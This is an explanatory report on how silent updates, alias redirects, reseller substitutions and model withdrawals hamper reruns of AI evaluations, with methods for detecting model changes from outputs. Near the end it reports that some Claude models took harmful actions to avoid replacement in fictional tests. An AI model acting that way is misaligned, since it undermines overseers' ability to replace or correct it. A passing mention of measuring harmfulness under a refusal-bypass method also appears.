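The redirect apparently didn't apply everywhere. On May 7, a user reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the free experimental name still returned answers labelled 03-25. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* wrote that the original model was still available through Vertex, Google's cloud platform. If so, two researchers could have requested "Gemini 2.5 Pro 03-25" in the same week and tested different models. Google later also redirected the 05-06 name to gemini-2.5-pro, according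 to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

Kilpatrick presented the redirect as a convenience that would give customers better coding and fewer function-calling errors at the same price, with "no action" required. That may suit an app owner who wants the best current model, but it can ruin a rerun, because the script keeps working and the researcher may record the results under the wrong version. Google updated the model card at the same time, so someone who checked it later would have found the new version there. An error message would have been more useful, and according to Google Cloud's *model versions*, requests for a retired model on Vertex typically return one.

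Techzine reports that an app developer named Darcy asked Google to restore consent-based settings that had let his app work with sensitive content. Another developer complained that existing prompts and evaluations were no longer reliable because they were actually running on a different model.

A product manager for the Gemini API replied in the thread *Massive Regression* that the previews had been meant to get feedback early and improve the model quickly. The manager conceded that developers need enough warning before a change, and committed Google to giving early notice and publishing guidelines on stability. Google's current rules include notice periods but don't rule out redirecting a preview name. It is fair to expect less stability from a preview than from a finished product, but the date in this preview's name didn't identify the version, and customers will reasonably assume that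 a date does.

### How much scores have changed between versions

The best-known measurements are from 2023, on models that are now long out of date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were asked whether each of 500 primes and 500 composites was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. These results show what could happen to someone using an alias that moved from the March snapshot to the June one. They don't show that a fixed snapshot changed, because both snapshots were available by name.

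Most of GPT-4's drop seems to come from a change in how it responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version followed the instruction and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version did not follow it and averaged about 4. The June version labeled almost every number composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half the numbers are prime. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

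Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected to the common reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. They argued that a model gets its capabilities in pretraining, while later fine-tuning can change whether it uses them in response to a particular prompt. They were criticising the first version of the study, which had tested only primes. When they tested 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

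Chen and colleagues' later test, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, seems to contradict this, since the March version got 84% right. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and the March version could spot an even number in one step.

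The objection is right about capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. But a change in behaviour is enough to prevent replication. Someone who repeated the March test on the June snapshot would have missed the original score by 33 points, whatever the reason.

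Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how model changes affect the detection of toxic comments. They took five models from the GPT-3.5 family and treated each of the 10 pairs as an update from the older model to the newer one. With four prompts and two datasets, that made 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33 of those 47.

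The 58.8% figure overstates the risk from silent updates, because most of the pairs are switches that a customer would make knowingly, such as from text-davinci-002 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Only one pair, the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, was an update that customers could receive through an alias without noticing. In Ma and colleagues' table, accuracy for that pair fell in 3 of 8 comparisons and rose in the other 5. The direction depended on the prompt. On 1,000 online comments, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. A researcher therefore can't apply one standard correction for an update to every test.

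The most recent of these studies, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026), covers a longer period. It tested GPT models at intervals over 18 months, using the same prompts each time to ask for the bandgaps (the energy an electron needs to start conducting) of the same compounds. It measured the typical prediction error in each round and reported how far that error deviated from its average at most. Its data run to December 2025.

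| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT model fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The smaller deviations are weak evidence that the models changed, because outputs vary from run to run and the largest of several deviations will look sizeable even if nothing has changed. Venugopal and colleagues mention this randomness as a possible cause.

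Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% deviation for GPT-4o to an undocumented change on November 20, 2024. OpenAI did release a GPT-4o snapshot with that date, but under its own dated name. A list of aliases in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* still has gpt-4o pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, and the list appears to date from June 2025 or later because it includes a model from that month. If the alias never moved to the November snapshot, something else must explain the jump, such as a change in serving or in the name that the researchers requested. They recorded the version strings and response data, which could help identify the cause.

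### Updates that come with new test results

A developer can make an update much easier to study by announcing it and testing both versions. OpenAI did this when it updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the August 15 version on the same tests.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
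|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Acceptable answers, emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Acceptable answers, extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Correct answers, SimpleQA | 46% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate, SimpleQA | 49% | 52% |

OpenAI filled the first three tests with difficult cases, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions. With that many, the two-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the three-point rise in hallucinations is slightly more than chance would normally produce. Someone who reran SimpleQA in mid-October and got the higher hallucination rate might have suspected an error in OpenAI's original result. The addendum gives a simpler explanation, but OpenAI didn't publish it until October 27, more than three weeks after the update.

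OpenAI published *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an updated version of that model family, on August 6, the day it put the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so each name referred to two models at once. The card distinguishes them by month. It also reports that Sol did significantly worse than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, though OpenAI did not see this decline in trials with real users.

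The card is less useful for measuring the difference between the July and August versions, because its main safety and health comparisons are with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August versions replaced in ChatGPT, rather than with the July versions.

On the same day, OpenAI also updated chat-latest and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol for production use. This suggests that chat-latest pointed to the August version of Sol, while gpt-5.6-sol still pointed to the July one. If that reading is right, API customers had about two months to rerun the August tests through chat-latest before OpenAI updated it again on October 7.

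Developers have good reasons to update a model in place. The October 2025 update reached ChatGPT users in distress without requiring them to choose a new model. Updating in place also gives every customer bug fixes and faster serving at once. Safety classifiers also have to change when people find new ways around them. Otherwise, a pinned model would stay open to attacks the developer already knew how to stop.

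These reasons justify changing the default version, but they are weaker grounds for removing access to the old one. Google could have offered 05-06 under a new name and left 03-25 unchanged until it withdrew the model. If the old version has a safety fault, the developer may not want the public to keep using it, but could still let vetted researchers request it by its full name.

### Pinning a version and recording the run

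An outsider who wants to pin a version should first check the provider's rules for that model, because a name without a date is fixed for some models and an alias for others. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, an Indonesian-language page of its API reference, describes a request that takes an alias and returns the full model ID. The outsider should put the full ID in the script and send one trial question to check the version name in the response.

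The script should repeat that check for every answer and stop if the name changes. This would have caught the Gemini redirect. The check will miss some changes, because the provider sets the name and can change the system without updating it. Statistical tests on the outputs can reveal some of those changes.

It also helps to set every option explicitly. OpenAI made medium the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.5, for example, so a script that leaves the setting blank may run at a different effort after moving to a new model. Some models don't let users set every option. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, doesn't accept a custom temperature.

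The outsider should run the whole evaluation within a short period, well before any announced retirement date, and read the provider's changelog before and after. For each run, the record should include:

- the model name in the request and the one in each response;
- the provider, platform and service tier, because the same name may lead to different versions on different platforms;
- the date and time of each request, with an identifier if the provider supports one;
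- every setting, including those left at their defaults, along with the system prompt, tools and test code;
- the complete answers, including refusals, cut-off responses and any notice that another model answered;
- copies of the system card and changelog as they stood that day.

Complete answers are worth storing because an average can hide changes in individual answers. In Ma and colleagues' comparisons, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong after a model change, and nearly every comparison had at least one such answer, even when overall accuracy improved.

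## Checking from outputs whether a model has changed

A customer of a closed model can find changes that the version name doesn't show only by comparing outputs. The customer collects answers to some prompts, sends the same prompts again later, and tests whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Methods differ mainly in which part of the output they compare, which determines how small a change they can find and how many requests they need.

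### Fixed probe prompts

The simplest check is to save the answers to a few dozen prompts, resend the prompts a month later, and count the answers that match exactly. This is cheap but unreliable, because an unchanged model often answers the same prompt differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight models on their own machines and compared the answers with those from commercial services offering the same models. They set the models to always pick the most likely next word, which should remove chance, but across 100 prompts the answers never matched exactly. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight open models list the rules and conditions in a prompt, several times each. The lists differed for 72% of the combinations of model and prompt.

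An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch is no evidence of a change. The tester has to send each test prompt several times at the start to find out how much the answers normally vary. Even then, counting exact matches will only catch large changes, such as the much shorter answers of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. The models Cai and colleagues questioned could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Telling a model in the system prompt that it was Meta's LLaMA often changed its answer.

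### Benchmark scores

Someone who has already run a benchmark can run it again and compare the two scores. The number of questions needed in each run is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies before and after the change. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. If accuracy fell from 60% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 questions in each run. With only 100 questions, accuracy would have to fall by about 20 points to give the same chance of detection.

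The formula treats the two runs as unrelated samples. Using the same questions in both runs and counting how many answers flip requires fewer questions. If 11% of answers go from right to wrong and 6% go from wrong to right, the score still falls by 5 points, but about 530 questions are enough to detect the drop.

A bigger difficulty is that different models can score nearly the same. Cai and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with a version quantised to 8 bits. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the original scored 78.17% and the quantised version 77.84%. By the formula above, telling those apart would take about 250,000 questions per run, but MMLU has only 14,042. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the quantised version scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%.

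Even unrelated models can be hard to tell apart on a single benchmark. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When they tested both models directly, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% on GPQA and Qwen scored 42.93%, a gap that would take about 13,700 questions to detect. A customer who checked only GPQA would probably have accepted the substitute. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen scored 3.33%.

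A large fall in a score is good evidence that something changed, provided the settings are the same. An unchanged score is only weak evidence that the model is the same.

### Many completions per prompt

An overall score discards most of the information in a model's answers, so it can miss an update. Suppose a test has 25 questions, and an update lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 50% on about half of them and raises it from 50% to 80% on the rest. The average stays at about 65%, and adding more questions of this kind would not reveal the update in the score. But if the tester asks each question ten times before the update and ten times after, and compares the results question by question, the differences add up instead of cancelling out. A standard chi-squared test comparing the 250 answers from before with the 250 from after would detect the update more than 95% of the time.

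The advantage of comparing answers question by question, rather than comparing total scores, depends on the kind of change. If an update lowered accuracy by exactly 5 points on every question, the question-by-question comparison would be no better. Real updates usually affect some questions more than others, and they also change the wording of answers that stay correct.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the wording too. Their test measures the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then computes, for each prompt,

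distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity between completions drawn from the two named groups. If nothing has changed, completions from different groups are as similar as completions from the same group, and the distance is about zero. As a simple example, suppose a model has two correct ways to answer a question and uses the first 80% of the time, but uses each equally often after an update. If S is the chance that two answers match, it is 0.68 within the old group, 0.50 within the new group and 0.50 between them, so the distance is 0.18. Accuracy is 100% both times.

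To check whether chance could explain the measured distance, the tester pools the old and new completions, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the measured one, the tester reports a change.

With 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt on each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of open-weight models, meaning it typically caught about three changes in four. It caught nearly every swap between different models, but only about 75% of those within the Llama family. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 1,530 questions above because the changes are of different kinds. Still, 250 short completions were enough to find changes that hardly affect benchmark scores.

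The test had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It is also weaker when a service returns plain text instead of separate tokens, as many do. Cai and colleagues had less success detecting 8-bit versions, with power below 20% for the smaller models. For a larger model, the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. Faults in real services can also affect only some answers. A bug at Anthropic in 2025 degraded responses to at most 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

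The test can also report trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran it on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test reported a difference in about 21% of trials. Anyone who gets a positive result should therefore read some of the completions before concluding that the model is different.

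Zhu and colleagues propose a test that sends each of 100 prompts to the service just once. It compares each answer with 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model and checks whether the service's answers rank evenly among them. The test generally did better than the completion test, though both mostly missed 8-bit quantisation. An outsider can't use it on a closed model because it requires a copy of the weights.

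### Prompts on which two answers tie

A fixed probe is much more sensitive if the tester chooses a prompt for which the model's top two candidates for the next token are almost tied. At each step, a model scores every possible next token, and at temperature zero it picks the one with the highest score. For most prompts, one token is clearly ahead, so a small change to the weights doesn't alter the output. When two tokens are almost tied, even a tiny change can alter which one the model picks.

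Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. To check later whether the model has changed, they sample each of the five prompts three times, for 15 one-token answers in all, and measure how much the mix of tokens differs from the baseline.

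Three answers to each of five prompts are enough because the effect is so strong. If an unchanged model splits evenly between two tokens on each prompt, it will give the same token three times in a row on a single prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. If a change to the model has made it always choose the same token on each prompt, this will happen in every check.

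The method worked well on small open models that the researchers had altered slightly by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. They measured performance as the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method reached 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 0.88 at $67 a year for the completion test.

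Tests found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints (each endpoint is one model offered by one provider). All of these were cheap models, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive ones. The method fails when the provider hides the reasoning that comes before the answer, because users then can't see the first token. It also requires a temperature at or near zero, which rules out models like GPT-6 Astra that don't accept a custom temperature.

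### Token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These reveal small shifts even when the chosen token stays the same. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so this method also requires repeated requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, an earlier paper from the same group, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and requested one token of output, ten times for each version. For each token, they averaged the logarithm of its probability and took the absolute difference between the two versions. They then averaged these differences over all the tokens. Shuffling the samples between versions shows how large a difference chance can produce.

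This method was compared with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The accuracy column uses the same scale, from 0.5 to 1.

| What the test compares | Answers per side | Accuracy | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each of 100 algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Completions for 25 prompts | 250 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities for one prompt | 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

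The algebra test did better than the completion test here. This is consistent with the case against benchmark scores, because the algebra test compared accuracy on each question, with ten answers per question, and so kept the differences that an overall score averages away. It also used four times as many answers as the completion test. The results for the algebra test and token probabilities are within each other's margins of error, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities is their lower cost.

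Comparing token probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but it can miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as an adjustment to its length. A filter that acts only on questions about viruses would presumably leave the answer to an unrelated prompt such as "x" unchanged, so anyone rerunning a biology test should include some biology prompts among the probes.

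The main obstacle to using token probabilities is that many endpoints don't return them. In 2025, 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. These endpoints included all the available xAI models and several from OpenAI. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic as returning no token probabilities in March 2025. A provider can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter.

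### What audits of commercial endpoints found

For open-weight models, auditors can compare a service's outputs with those of the published weights. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving four Llama models this way in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. They found that 11 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Auditors can't tell from the test whether the cause was a substitution, quantisation or a faulty setting. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, as the paper discloses.

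Other audits have looked for changes over time. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found one suspected change on xAI's 14 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19. The OpenAI result is somewhat reassuring about its pinned models, but the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and would have missed small changes. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details of the suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

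In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues used near-tied prompts to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the other suspected changes in the two studies have no such confirmation.

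Zhang and colleagues identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, partly because official access is expensive or unavailable in some countries. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model the service named.

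In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11. But a failed check is better evidence that a service isn't running the model it claims than of which model it is running instead. The tool identified "GPT-5" from two services as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025. A model that small is unlikely to do so well, so the tool may have misidentified the substitute, or the services may have switched between models.

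Passing a check doesn't prove that a model is unchanged either. Through all three resellers, "Gemini-2.5-flash" had the right fingerprint, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 83.82% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. Its answers were also less harmful through the resellers, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness under one method of getting around refusals, compared with 0.90 through Google. A researcher who reran a safety test through a reseller could have concluded that the published result was too pessimistic. The completion test also missed 18.67% of the substitutions in the trial with known models.

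*KBF* (2026) reports better results with questions at the edge of what a model knows. Its method compares a reseller with the official service. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 control runs. With so few controls, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. The substitutions would also save a reseller a meaningful amount of money, so the result may not carry over to a developer's small updates.

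The reseller results give anyone rerunning an evaluation a strong reason to buy access from the developer or a documented partner. They are not evidence that OpenAI or Google swapped their own models, because the auditors used the official services as the reference.

### Recording a baseline on release day

A closed model has no public reference weights, so the only available reference is an earlier sample of outputs from the same service, which Gao and colleagues suggest using to track changes over time. An outsider can use this sample to show that the model served today differs from the one served when the sample was taken, but not that the sample came from the version the developer tested.

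If a sample of a model's outputs from release day matches one taken six months later, an outsider has some evidence that the product hasn't changed. But even if the system card says its scores came from the final snapshot, the outsider has only the developer's word that this snapshot was the one released. If the scores came from a near-final checkpoint, as some did in the o1 card, they describe a different model from the released one. Reproducing the developer's scores wouldn't prove that the tested and released models are the same, because different models can score alike. To link the two, the developer would have to supply evidence such as a hash or proof from secure hardware.

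A baseline is still worth having, and nobody can collect it later. The best time is release day, when the product has had the least time to drift from the version in the card. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write about 25 prompts, some of them on the subject of the evaluation, and keep them private until the work is finished. A provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and treat them differently.
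2. On release day, call the model from the developer's own service by its full name, and collect at least ten completions per prompt. Add token probabilities if the service returns them, and near-tied prompts if it accepts a temperature of zero.
3. Repeat this a day or two later. If the provider has announced no change, the difference between the two samples gives an idea of the normal variation.
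4. Run the same prompts just before and just after the evaluation, and at intervals during a long one.
5. Choose the threshold for a change in advance, and confirm any positive result with a fresh sample. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year.
6. Keep every raw answer, along with the same details as for the evaluation runs.

If the test finds a change, evaluators shouldn't report the new scores as a rerun on the release version, even if the cause is a filter or a faster server. If it finds no change, they should state which test they used and how many samples they took, so readers can judge how large a change the test could have missed.

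Raw answers can also outlast the model. Four of the eight endpoints that Sarkar measured were gone within ten weeks. Researchers who later publish their prompts, settings and answers also give a baseline to others, including people who only start looking for the model months after its release.

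## When the tested version is withdrawn

Providers withdraw most commercial model versions within about two years, and some within months. A provider first deprecates a version, which means it announces the withdrawal. It later retires the version, after which ordinary requests no longer reach the model. OpenAI calls this last stage "shutdown".

### Why providers withdraw models

Developers withdraw models mainly because of the cost of serving them. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Each model needs machines with its weights loaded, even when few customers use it, and those machines can't be used for the newest release.

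A developer with limited capacity can close a model to new users before deprecating it. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on November 2 and withdrew both on December 1. In October, before the deprecation, a researcher who had never used Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have rerun an evaluation on it through this API.

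### How much warning customers get

Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Users of Claude Opus 3 had more than six months' notice, but the five notices Anthropic issued between December 2025 and September 2026 gave only 60 to 62 days. A researcher who submitted a paper on the day of such a notice would probably still be waiting for reviews when the model was retired.

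OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Outsiders would especially want to repeat the published safety tests of a model withdrawn over a safety problem, but this exception could leave them less time to do so. OpenAI has also given less notice than its stated minimum suggests. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027, although neither is named as a preview or a specialised variant.

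Both companies email customers who are using the model. Anyone who plans to rerun a test but isn't using the model yet won't get that email and has to watch the deprecation pages instead. OpenAI's API also returns a shutdown date for models that have one, so a script can check for it.

### How long recent models lasted

The table counts from the release date for Google's models and from the date in the full model name for the others. That date can be slightly earlier than the release. Claude Opus 3, for example, has February 29, 2024 in its name, but Anthropic released it in March. Withdrawal dates after December 5, 2026 are only scheduled.

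| Model | Counted from | Withdrawal | Months | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jan 5, 2026 | 22 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 12 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | Aug 6, 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 | 29 | 92 |
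| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 20 | 183 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 16 | 183 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 5, 2025 | Jun 1, 2026 | 16 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 17, 2025 | Dec 1, 2026 | 17 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Nov 18, 2025 | Mar 9, 2026 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 5 | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 2 | None in the release notes |
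| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 | 2 | 14 |

Ten Claude models had retirement dates between October 2025 and November 2026, and their median lifetime was about 13.5 months. The two that lasted longest, Opus 3 and Haiku 3, date from early 2024. The other eight lasted 12 to 16 months. For models still in service, Anthropic gives a tentative date before which it doesn't expect to retire them. The latest of these is November 9, 2027, exactly one year after the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone who wants to rerun tests from a new Claude system card can therefore plan on having about a year to do so.

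Google has recently replaced some models much faster. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until December 31. It withdrew the model after eight weeks. Google is due to withdraw Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced as its most capable model, after nine weeks.

The withdrawn Gemini names often keep working, whereas requests for retired Claude models fail and OpenAI's standard API rejects requests for models that have been shut down. Google now sends requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and since December 1 it has sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro there too. As with the dated preview name in 2025, a rerun script that doesn't check the version in each response may keep collecting answers from the wrong model, even if it uses a stable name.

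A model can also remain available on one platform after it is withdrawn from another. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on November 16, more than five weeks after Google rerouted requests for those names on the Gemini API. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models from many developers, sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, and Google Cloud does the same for the Claude models it manages. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable Gemini model a month before retiring it, so new users may have less time than the retirement date suggests.

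Parts of the original test set-up can disappear before the model does. Anthropic removed temperature and two other sampling settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so a script that sets the temperature on an older Claude model must request an earlier API version. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool, Evals, to shut down on November 30, so anyone who kept a test there had to move it. Researchers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model lose their version when the base model shuts down.

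These dates affect two of the disputes about changed models. After December 11, outsiders can no longer rerun ARC Prize's puzzles on the released o3 through the standard API. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will be withdrawn on January 14. After that, it will be hard to test whether a switch to that snapshot explains the jump in error that Venugopal and colleagues measured.

### What researchers lose

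Sarkar measured how consistently eight open models extract the rules in a prompt, using one commercial service between May 30 and June 11, 2026. When Sarkar checked on August 17 which models were still available, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 named anywhere in the study. It withdrew them in two batches, on June 16 and July 15. The second batch included four of the eight models in the main results table, among them Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had ranked second for consistency.

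The withdrawals also limited a follow-up experiment. Sarkar tested whether the models would rank in the same order on real prompts whose rules were not marked. Only four models appeared in both experiments, because the service had retired half of the original panel. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but chance alone would produce a correlation that strong among four models about one time in five.

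An earlier version of the study called models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, structurally inaccessible. The DeepSeek model had failed in all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own software was at fault, because it ended any request after 60 seconds and some reasoning models need longer. By then the service had retired the models, so Sarkar could not establish the cause and withdrew the claim.

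Sarkar could still check much of the rest because the study had kept 293 raw outputs, which could be compared with the rules marked in the prompts without calling any model again. The comparison showed that the more consistent model was not always more accurate. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, but it found only 84% of the marked rules, while the smaller model found 94%. Sarkar writes that if only summary tables had survived, half the paper would be unfalsifiable.

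Sarkar notes that other researchers had run into the problem earlier. Johnson and Obradovich (2024) report in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. Readers can still inspect the data and code, but they can't generate the answers again. Angermeir and colleagues (2025) report the same problem on a larger scale in *Reflections on the reproducibility of commercial LLM performance in empirical software engineering studies*. According to Sarkar, they identify deprecated models as the only obstacle to reproduction that is specific to commercial models. Missing code or data can spoil any computational study, but researchers can often fix that themselves, whereas they can't restore a model that a company has stopped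 serving.

### A withdrawn endpoint and lost weights

Losing text-davinci-003 was more serious than losing Gemma 3 12B from one service. Google published Gemma's weights, so anyone with a copy can still run the model. Its 12 billion weights take up about 24 GB at two bytes each, which fits on one large graphics card. OpenAI never published the weights of text-davinci-003, so outsiders had no way to use the model after they lost access to the endpoint.

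Larger open models are harder to keep using after a host withdraws them. In July 2026, Google Cloud announced that it would retire 16 open-model endpoints on October 21. One served a Qwen coding model with 480 billion weights, which take up about 480 GB even at one byte each. Running it requires several expensive GPUs, so many research groups would need another provider. Popular models may be available elsewhere. For example, another of the 16 endpoints served gpt-oss-20b, which the service in Sarkar's study still offered in August.

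Downloading a model's published weights may not give a researcher the same model that a service provided. Sarkar requested each model by name and could not verify that the service ran the published files, so a different result on Google's original weights would not prove the study wrong.

For closed models, an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer has archived the weights or deleted them, since requests fail in either case. If the developer archived them, it can run the model again and give researchers or regulators access without reopening it to the public.

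### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". Anthropic called this a small, low-cost step that would let it make past models available again.

Lost research was one of four concerns behind the promise. Anthropic also mentioned users who value particular models and the possibility that retirement affects a model's welfare. The fourth concern was safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

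Anthropic's promise to archive model weights helps with reruns only indirectly. To rerun a test, someone must load the weights onto suitable machines with code that still works, and Anthropic has not promised to do that on request. It has promised to keep a report on each deprecated model, including an interview in which the model comments on its own development and use. It doesn't mention keeping the serving code, system prompts or classifiers, which a close rerun might also need.

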